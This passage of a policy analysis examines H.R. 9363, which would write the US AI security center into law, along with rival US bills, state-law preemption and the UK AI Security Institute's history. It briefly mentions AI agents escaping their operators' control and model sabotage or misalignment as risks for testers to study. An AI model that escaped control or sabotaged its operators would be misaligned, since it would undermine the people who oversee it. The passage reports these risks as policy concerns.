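| Limits on regulation | Director gets no regulatory power; separate rules say the bill gives none to any other agency and changes no existing reporting requirement | Director gets no regulatory power; the separate rules are gone |

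The committee's version of the bill gives less protection to standards work, which Kratsios put first, than the June 16 draft did nine days earlier. The draft would have required the center to publish standards, guidelines and best practices itself. Under the committee's version, the center could still publish guidance, such as NIST's November draft on uplift, but would not have to.

The committee also changed who decides which models are covered. In either version, the definition must be public within 180 days, and the center can update it. But the bill would not repeal the president's June order, which gives the NSA a similar decision. The government could therefore have two lists of covered models, one public and one secret, written by different agencies for different purposes.

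### Influence, secrecy and staff

One clause would require the government to include the center's director in "any interagency process convened by the Executive Office of the President" on AI policy. The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office.

Publication is optional. The director "may" make any evaluation public, as the director thinks appropriate.

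The confidentiality clause is stricter. It exempts whatever a company gives the center from the Freedom of Information Act and forbids the center to make it public without the company's consent. It also bars governments from using the information to regulate that company. It is unclear how this would apply to test results, which the center produces itself from a model the company supplied. A cautious director would probably ask the company before publishing anything about an unreleased American model, but would not have to ask about an open-weight Chinese model, because anyone can download it. The bill would therefore tend to preserve the pattern of CAISI's best-known assessments, which all covered Chinese models.

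The secretary could hire as many ordinary staff as the budget allowed. The secretary could also hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay, and offer them as much as the vice president's salary. That is still far less than leading AI companies pay, but it would help with the recruitment problem that Kratsios described to Congress.

The director would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The center could exchange information and staff with similar bodies abroad, such as the UK institute, except those in foreign adversary countries. The secretary would report to Congress each year on the center's budget, goals and shortages of expert staff, and on any new AI abilities that could affect national security.

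The bill has a five-year sunset, so if it became law in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031. It would be in force for the change of administration in January 2029, but Congress would have to renew it to cover the one in January 2033.

### The June 25 markup

At the markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, the committee adopted three amendments to the substitute by voice vote, all from Democrats. Whitesides (2026), in *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, added autonomous AI research and development to the risks that voluntary evaluations may cover, where the center considers it practicable. He also required the center to assess how far AI systems can contribute to scientific breakthroughs. Under the same title, Foster (2026) extended the standards work to AI agents, which act on their own to pursue a user's goal, and Foushee (2026)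 added testing that helps people understand why a model behaves as it does.

Foushee withdrew another amendment, which would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats and created a duty to look at AI systems that pose risks to children. Without it, the list mostly covers things that people do to a model and does not include a model acting against its operator's wishes. A director could still study such behavior under the open-ended duty, or as a "flaw" in an AI system, which the center may evaluate, but would not have to. The attack on Hugging Face became public a month after the markup.

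The main disagreement was over money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 special hires. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew one on funding and loan repayment.

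The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, but did not want the funding question to "undermine future progress on the bill". Transformer gave a more specific reason, a procedural rule that bars a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The center's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the committee's record lists them as offered and withdrawn. The ceiling would still explain why Obernolte gave up an amendment that both Babin and Lofgren were inclined to support.

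Even $20 million would be twice what the center received in fiscal 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that under the bill the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

### Where the bill stands

The committee voted 29 to 0 to send the bill to the House, and it has not moved since. It is one of 11 bills that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan split from their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said that they could be combined into one bill for a vote in December.

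The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 24, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The version it described would give the center $100 million a year through 2029, as in the longer draft. This suggests that the center's best chance in 2026 was as part of a package that would also displace many state AI laws, a step most Democrats oppose.

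Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and a member has to reintroduce them. H.R. 9363 would probably find support in the new Congress, since Democrats on the committee voted for it and wrote all three amendments the committee adopted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Whitesides now co-chairs a new cross-party AI caucus in the House. But they also reported that Trahan was rewriting a companion bill on frontier safety and might go ahead without Obernolte, so the partnership behind the package may not last.

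### The events of 2025 and 2026 under the bill

Suppose the committee's version had become law before Trump took office in January 2025, with "US AI Safety Institute" as the center's legal name. For each event, the table gives the clause that would have come closest to forbidding it.

| Event | Closest clause | Would the bill have forbidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| First renaming, June 2025 | Name | Yes, for the legal name; no, for the new duties |
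| Director forced out, April 2026 | Appointment by the secretary | No |
| Notice of testing agreements removed, May 2026 | Process for voluntary agreements | No |
| Halt to published assessments, June 2026 | Optional publication | Doubtful |
| Center left out of security planning, June and July 2026 | Seat in White House processes | In some cases |
| Second renaming, fall 2026 | Name | Yes, for the legal name |
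| Plan to move senior staff to the White House, October 2026 | Location in NIST | No, unless the whole center moved |

A statute is best at preventing closure, and none of these events was an attempt to close the center. Between January and June 2025, Commerce could have closed the institute with an internal decision, which the bill would have made illegal. Transformer argued that codifying the center would protect it both from a hostile administration that wanted to eliminate it and from political influence. The bill's text supports the first claim well, but it gives much weaker protection against political influence, which is mostly what happened in 2026.

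### Names and duties

An administration cannot easily change a name set in law, and the September 2026 order did not apply to such names. If a statute had named the center, that name would therefore have stayed the same in the statute, in the budget, and in contracts that must use the legal name.

The center's name might not have stayed the same on its website. In 2025 Trump authorized the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War without waiting for Congress to change its legal name. H.R. 9363 still refers to the "Secretary of Defense", while the president's June 2026 order refers to the Secretary of War. The center could have ended up with two names in the same way. But agencies do not always follow such orders closely. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some were still using "AI".

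Congress could close this gap by requiring the center to use its legal name in all public communications. This would add little to the government's daily work, but a later secretary would need an act of Congress to correct a bad name. There is some reason to worry about this, because the bill's choice of "Security and Innovation" reflects the politics of 2026 about as much as "Standards and Innovation" reflected those of 2025.

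Most of the duties Lutnick assigned to the center in June 2025 are compatible with the bill, and some, such as comparing American and adversaries' systems, are in it. The duty to resist foreign regulation is not in the bill, but the bill would not stop a secretary from adding it. The bill requires evaluations of both American and adversaries' systems, so Lutnick could not have ordered the center to stop evaluating American models. He could have cut those evaluations to a handful, though, because the bill sets no minimum number.

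Congress could fix this by making the list of duties exclusive, or by reserving a share of the center's budget for evaluations. An exclusive list would quickly become outdated. AI agents escaping their operators' control became an urgent problem after the committee had finished its list, and the center could work on guidance for such incidents in October only because it was free to take up new subjects. A reserved share of the budget would be less rigid, but it would still constrain the director in a year when, for example, a widely used standard mattered more than another round of tests.

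### The director

H.R. 9363 would not have protected Collin Burns's job. A department head who can appoint an official can normally dismiss that official too, unless Congress provides otherwise, and the bill does not. White House officials could still have asked Burns to resign after four days, as they did, and Lutnick could have dismissed him if he refused.

The bill would not have helped much with the vacancy Chris Fall left in July either. Its three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment, so leaving the post without a permanent director would have been legal. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason for Fall's resignation.

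Congress could give the director a fixed term, say five years, and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of duty. This would protect a competent director from being fired over a dispute between the White House and the director's former employer. But it would make it hard to remove a director who was bad at the job, and the courts might strike it down, as they did with the protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

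A lighter rule would require the secretary to send Congress written reasons 30 days before dismissing a director. A similar rule already applies to inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within. In Burns's case, it would have produced a public explanation, which the White House has never given, and might have caused some embarrassment. But a president could ignore the rule, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the notice the law required.

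Congress could also apply the three-month deadline whenever the post becomes vacant. The secretary would then have less time to find a good candidate in a field where the government already struggles to recruit, and there would be no obvious penalty for missing the deadline.

### Notices and assessments

White House officials would not have violated this bill by having CAISI take down its notice about agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The bill would require the director to offer a process for agreements, but not to announce them. Its clause on optional publication covers evaluations and assessments, not notices about agreements. The confidentiality clause might even give officials an excuse to remove the notice if a company had not agreed to be named.

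A public register of agreements would close the gap. It could list each developer, the date and the general kind of testing, and the center would have to update it within a month of each signing. Some companies might be slower to sign, particularly smaller ones that do not want customers to wonder why the government is testing their models. Large developers would probably not mind much, because several already publicize their work with government testers.

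The June 2026 halt to published assessments is the hardest case. Under the bill, the center's director decides whether to publish, and neither the Commerce Secretary nor Cairncross, who was among those who ordered the halt, has a role in that decision. Had it been law, Fall, as director, could have answered that Congress had given the choice to him.

He might not have done so. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a president may make a decision that Congress has assigned to a particular official, or may only dismiss the official who refuses. The answer makes little practical difference to a director without job protection. After what had happened to Burns, Fall would have known that he could lose his job for refusing. The word "may" also means that a director who gives in breaks no law.

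The committee's new clause on publication review might make it harder for officials to rewrite a finding, because NIST's scientists would have reviewed it first. But the clause applies when the center publishes something and does not require it to publish.

Congress would have to change "may" to "shall". A workable version might require a public summary within 60 days of each evaluation of a model already on the market, unless the director certifies to Congress that publication would endanger national security. The deadline is realistic, since CAISI and the UK institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. The exception would allow secrecy where security requires it, but an administration could abuse it, and the public would learn nothing from any evaluation the exception covered.

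This rule would burden the center more than any of the others. Its access to unreleased models depends on the developers' consent, and they might withhold it if they expected the results to be published. Limiting the duty to released models avoids some of this, but it also leaves out the tests CAISI did before release, which are the ones outsiders cannot repeat. Even a summary can be risky, because a report that a model found flaws in a certain kind of software can show attackers where to look. Preparing reports would also leave a small staff less time for testing.

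The bill's annual report to Congress would have been a partial compromise. Members who asked in August why the assessments had stopped could have expected a yearly account of new and dangerous AI abilities, regardless of what the White House wanted to publish. But the secretary would have written the report, and it would not have had to include results for any particular model.

### A seat in the room

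The clause on White House processes would have applied most clearly to Gold Eagle, a program the White House launched in July 2026 to coordinate vulnerability reports across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments were taking part but CAISI was not. The clause would also have covered the Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in October, since the White House set it up and, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, gave it 120 days to make recommendations on AI policy.

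The June order is a less clear case. Trump signed it, but it gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, so the administration's lawyers could argue that those agencies convened the process rather than the Executive Office of the President. The national security memorandum of June 5 would probably fall outside the clause, because it is a document rather than a process. The White House could leave the center out of the text and still invite its director to the meetings.

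Even if the center's director had had a clear right to attend, the NSA's director would still have decided which models were "covered". The White House could also have ignored the clause without much legal risk, because federal offices rarely sue each other and the center's director would have been suing the people who could dismiss him. When signing bills, presidents have often objected to clauses that tell them whom to consult. The clause would mainly have given Congress something specific to complain about and a reason to ask for documents.

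A stronger clause would name any process that departments run under a presidential order, and would require a written technical assessment from the center before an agency sets the threshold for a covered model. That wording would have guaranteed CAISI's staff a part in the June work, but it would also slow the work down. The June order allowed 60 days for the whole process, and the center might not have had enough people with the security clearances to take part. A president facing a sudden threat may have good reason to give the job to the NSA, which knows more about how foreign hackers operate, and would not want to wait for a civilian office's assessment.

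### Moving people without moving the center

The bill would put the center "in" NIST, so a secretary could not transfer the whole organization to the White House. But the plan CNA reported in October was to move three senior officials. Existing law lets a department lend its employees to the White House, and H.R. 9363 does not limit this.

The bill also does not specify who may give the center instructions. It has the secretary act "through the Under Secretary" only in establishing the center and appointing its director, so this wording does not conflict with Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him. After that, the bill gives the duties to the director and does not specify whose advice the director should take.

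One remedy would be a rule barring anyone outside the Commerce Department from directing an evaluation or changing its findings. This would address critics' fear that officials will soften results to please the industry, while still letting the White House ask for advice. But it can be hard to tell a request for advice from an attempt to direct the work. Officials who choose which models the center should test first, or ask for a finding to be explained again, could be seeking advice or directing the evaluation.

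Congress could also forbid the center's senior staff to work elsewhere for more than a month or so at a time. That would have stopped the October plan, but it would also have blocked the kind of exchange the bill encourages, since the secretary is supposed to consider, in each annual report, rotating experts between the center and other agencies. Perhaps the least burdensome rule would require the secretary to notify Congress whenever a senior official of the center goes to work elsewhere in the government. Members would then have heard about the October plan from the Commerce Department instead of from a news site.

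## Other US bills: more power, another department, or mandatory review

H.R. 9363 would leave the US center much as it is, a small office in NIST that tests models when their developers agree. Other proposals from 2026 would change who does the testing and whether companies can refuse it.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Must developers take part? | Who appoints the head | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
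| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, February) | The center, in NIST | No | Commerce Department | No sum in the sponsors' announcement |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | The center, in Commerce, and private auditors with its license | Audits yes, the center's own tests no | Commerce Secretary | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Private auditors, mostly with a license from a new under secretary | Yes, above certain sizes | Commerce Secretary | Registration fees; no sum in the sponsors' summary |
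| American AI Security Act (House, November) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes | President, with the Senate's consent | The NSA's classified budget |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Private evaluators on a Commerce register | Yes | No government evaluator to lead | Developers may pay the evaluators |

### Two ways to codify the center

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) describes a center that would stay in NIST and write voluntary guidelines, benchmarks and documentation standards with industry. Companies could also test their systems in facilities that NIST would share with the national laboratories. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024 that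 would have codified the AI Safety Institute, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The sponsors say the new version is in line with President Trump's AI Action Plan and the center's 2025 renaming. In the House, California Democrat Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) also has a section on the center.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, would give the center a different job. It has the Commerce Secretary set up the center but doesn't place it in NIST. Transformer read this as a move out of NIST, though the section wouldn't stop a secretary from leaving it there. The draft lists 27 duties for the center, and a few, such as listing occupations that need AI training, have little to do with testing models.

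The center's most important new duty would be to license independent verification organizations, which are private auditors of AI developers. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $500 million in yearly revenue and had trained a model with over $10^{26}$ computing operations. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety plan and whether the plan is good enough, then report to the center. The company would not have to take the auditor's advice. The center could refer violations to the Attorney General and revoke a bad auditor's license.

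Under the draft, a plan is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Auditors would have to consider the probability and size of both. The definition gives no method for weighing them, so a lot would depend on the standards the center set for auditors.

Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million a year, but the director could also charge auditors and large developers fees, up to the cost of the work, and spend them without an appropriation. None of the other bills comes as close to giving the center independent funding.

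But the section that creates the center would expire after three years. If the draft became law in December 2026, the center would lose its statutory basis in December 2029, less than a year into the next president's term, so a president who disliked the center could simply let the section expire.

### The FRONTIER Act leaves the center out

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the draft's Commerce provisions, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced the result on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill does not codify the center, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers all nine sections, does not mention it. The secretary of Commerce would appoint a new under secretary for AI Security, who would license auditors.

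The sponsors may have left codification to H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee had approved a month earlier. If both bills passed, Commerce would have an under secretary with power over developers and a center that tests their models, but apparently no rule about how the two should work together.

The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grow with a company's size. Any developer above the $10^{26}$ threshold would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue, would also publish a safety plan, register with the under secretary, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan. Only developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed auditor to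 judge whether the plan is adequate.

The strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

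Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The bill gives government testers no set role in this process. A sensible secretary would ask CAISI for its view, but the bill would not require the secretary to give CAISI's evaluations more weight than they get now. They seem to have had little effect on Commerce's decision about Anthropic's models in June 2026.

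### Review by the NSA, or by a judge

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. MeriTalk reported that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before releasing them, and again after substantial changes. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Commerce would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

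The president's June order also allows 30 days, but it is voluntary. Under the bill, a developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Anthropic's draft bill became public on October 16, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with Commerce, assess developers periodically, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Commerce could not suspend the model on its own, and no other agency could suspend it at all. The rules would probably apply only to the biggest companies, since the policy framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large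 models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Anthropic has an interest in having a judge decide, because in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of protecting itself at the expense of safety. He also quoted the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock added that weakening those two powers might make some sense to people who do not trust the executive branch, since they are the powers a president could most easily abuse against an AI company he or she disliked.

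### Commerce, the NSA or the Energy Department

Transformer reported that some lawmakers on the House Science Committee have considered moving the center from the Commerce Department to another department. Commerce's official mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that an American product is dangerous.

Commerce's record on chip exports gives this worry some support. Lau and colleagues reported that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though none had shipped. But the administration as a whole decided to allow such sales, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, so another department might have done the same.

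The NSA has the cleared staff that Commerce lacks. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations cannot replace government reviews because they don't have the capacity or the security clearances. Classified testing also makes sense when a test produces a working method of attack.

The main drawback is secrecy. NIST publishes drafts and asks for comments, and CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 described their tests in enough detail for outsiders to criticize them. The NSA's criteria under the June order are classified, and the public would probably learn little from its reviews under Gottheimer's bill. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it might want to keep secret a flaw that a model had found rather than have it fixed. Foreign customers could reasonably question a review by such an agency.

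The move would not protect the testers from politics either. The Senate confirms the NSA's director, but the president can dismiss the director at will, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025.

The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they have secure buildings and cleared scientists, but they also publish a great deal of ordinary research. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the department that developers of advanced AI would have to join. Transformer noted that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its partners' products.

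The best argument for keeping the center in Commerce may be that it is already there. A move would disrupt a small staff that is hard to replace. The pressure on CAISI in 2026 also came mostly from the White House, which can put the same pressure on any department. The Young-Cantwell bill in the Senate and H.R. 9363 in the House would codify the center without moving it, and could still use other departments' strengths. The Young-Cantwell bill does this with the national laboratories, and H.R. 9363 allows classified tests.

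### Would compulsory testing make the center stronger?

The case for mandatory review starts with the center's weakness in 2026, when neither companies nor officials had to listen to it. On September 16 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They wrote in a letter, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement just when a test would be most useful, such as before releasing a model it suspects is dangerous.

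The argument against giving an evaluation body more power is that it would attract more opposition. The AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration in 2025 perhaps partly because it could not stop anyone from doing anything. A body that can delay a product worth billions of dollars gives companies a reason to lobby against it, and a new president a reason to close it or put a loyalist in charge. A loyalist with such powers could also do more harm than one who only writes reports.

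Some of the bills would make it fairly easy for a hostile administration to disable the powers they create. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to have a licensed auditor within a year of the under secretary first licensing one that can take on the work, so the duty would never begin if the under secretary rejected every applicant. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds of size and computing power, but only to exclude developers who present no catastrophic risk. Under Gottheimer's bill, an administration could leave the NSA's review team short of staff, and developers could release their models once the deadline passed.

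Other duties would more easily survive a change of administration. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan needs no license and would begin a year after enactment, whoever was in office. State attorneys general who signed up to receive incident reports could sue companies that broke the rules, but the federal Attorney General could pause a state's case by filing one over the same violations.

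It might also help to keep the testers separate from the official who has the power, as the FRONTIER Act would do if H.R. 9363 also passed. Companies would then lobby the under secretary, and the center could keep testing, though there is a risk that it would still be ignored. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the secretary to publish the center's assessment or send it to Congress with each emergency order, but the sponsors' summary mentions no such rule.

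Developers have often voluntarily given CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards. If testing were compulsory, a company might hand over only what the law requires, so the law would need to specify the kind of access as well as the deadline.

### How preemption slowed the broad bills

Congress can codify the center without preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. The two became linked in a political bargain because technology companies and many Republicans want one national set of rules and are more willing to accept federal duties if state duties disappear. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not constrain regulation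 at either the state or federal level.

The Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), published when the draft was released. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Republicans, wrote to oppose the preemption. They expected the tech industry to "weaponize such a provision in court" against other state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Transformer reported that the preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance in this Congress.

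The precedent was also unfavorable, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to new state obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have laws on these subjects, so they still had reason to object. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that turns the clause into "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that industry might end up with the same patchwork it has now. The trade group had estimated that full preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the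 group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

The Senate had a similar problem. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill under negotiation between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Preemption was probably one of several obstacles, since the senators were also debating what companies should have to prove to the Commerce Secretary.

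Meanwhile, the center's supporters lost time. At the start of the summer, the proposal to codify it was part of a draft that most Democrats would not accept, and in late November House Republicans still hoped to pass it in a package with preemption. Separating the two would give H.R. 9363 a better chance of passing, but supporters of preemption would lose one of the few popular things they can offer in negotiations.

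### What the November election changed

Like H.R. 9363, every bill in this section lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected chip exports to be the AI issue most likely to advance before then. Members of both parties are trying to attach export limits to the annual defense bill, which has carried AI provisions before.

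Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, enough to choose which bills get a vote, but they would usually need four Republican senators to end debate. Trump will be president until January 2029. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

The majority's plans have also become more ambitious. Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, co-sponsored the voluntary bill in February but was proposing much stricter rules by October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes federal standards written by NIST, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before developers release the most dangerous models. Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, also wants NIST to lead a process for testing and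 verifying models. Both senators would keep the work in NIST, while Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act may keep the separate under secretary.

Another bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal safety agency. Such an agency could have stronger powers than the center, but it might take years to recruit experts, and Obernolte warned against creating this kind of new body.

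There is still no consensus about which of these ideas belong in a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. He seems likelier to sign a short bill that writes the center into law and gives it more money than one that requires testing. But Democrats who have just won both chambers may not want to settle for the short bill, at least at first. They could also raise the center's funding through the yearly spending bills, which would also need Trump's signature but are much harder for a president to refuse.

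## The UK institute: continuity without a statute

The UK institute has never had a statutory basis, yet it has outlasted two prime ministers, a change of ruling party and the department that housed it. By contrast, the bills to codify the US center are based on the idea that a testing body needs a law to last.

### From a taskforce to an institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. None of these steps needed an act of Parliament.

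After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new government could have closed the institute with another announcement, but it kept the name, the staff and the chair. Hogarth was still chair two years later, under a third prime minister.

The change of ruling party was a fairly gentle test of the institute. Labour had not campaigned against it, and the party's manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). A government that means to regulate those companies needs people who understand their products. The UK institute has not yet faced a government that disliked its purpose, whereas the US institute faced a president who had promised to repeal his predecessor's AI order.

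### The February 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name in Munich and called the changes "the logical next step", according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. He explained them more fully in a written statement to Parliament on February 24. Kyle (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute* that the team's work did not center on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, through programs such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

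Kyle presented the rest as unchanged. He wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", which were serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle removed bias from the institute's stated mission, even if the staff had never spent much time on it. The Conservative government's launch announcement in 2023 had listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore. But the tests that the institute published with its American counterpart in 2024 covered biology, cyber abilities, software development and safeguards, and did not measure bias.

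He also added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would work more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their weights were public.

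Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The word "security" in the British name therefore covers loss of control, an older concern that Lutnick left out of his list of duties for the US center four months later.

Ministers described the institute in much the same way afterwards. In July 2025, Clark told a member of Parliament that the government had set it up to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). The institute also launched a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000 to study subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge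 Fund launched for AI security research*.

### A third prime minister

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. On his first day he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that he also scrapped the post of technology secretary and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet.

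The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (fact sheet, July 22, 2026) put the institute under the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office would drive the overall strategy.

None of this needed a vote in Parliament. A British prime minister can create and abolish departments, and a 1975 act lets the government transfer a minister's legal duties to another minister by order. The institute had no legal duties to transfer, so the government only had to announce the changes.

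People close to the institute were still worried. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, and the former government AI adviser Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". The administrative change also lagged behind the announcement, and at the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

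The institute's leadership also changed, with less disruption than in Washington. Jade Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would leave both full-time jobs for personal reasons and become the institute's vice-chair. By then the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI.

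### Seven items, before and after

The table has a separate column for the period since July 2026, because Burnham changed the reporting line without changing the name.

| Item | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to February 2025 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 to July 2026 | AI Security Institute, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Understand the risks of advanced AI, including social harms | Understand serious AI risks with security implications | Same |
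| Tasks | Test models, do research, share findings | Same, plus work on criminal misuse | Same, plus international standards and plans for incidents with AI agents |
| Budget | £100 million to start, through the taskforce | £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review | An additional £120 million |
| Staff | More than 30 technical staff in May 2024 | Former GCHQ official becomes interim director in September 2025 | "Over a hundred" technical experts |
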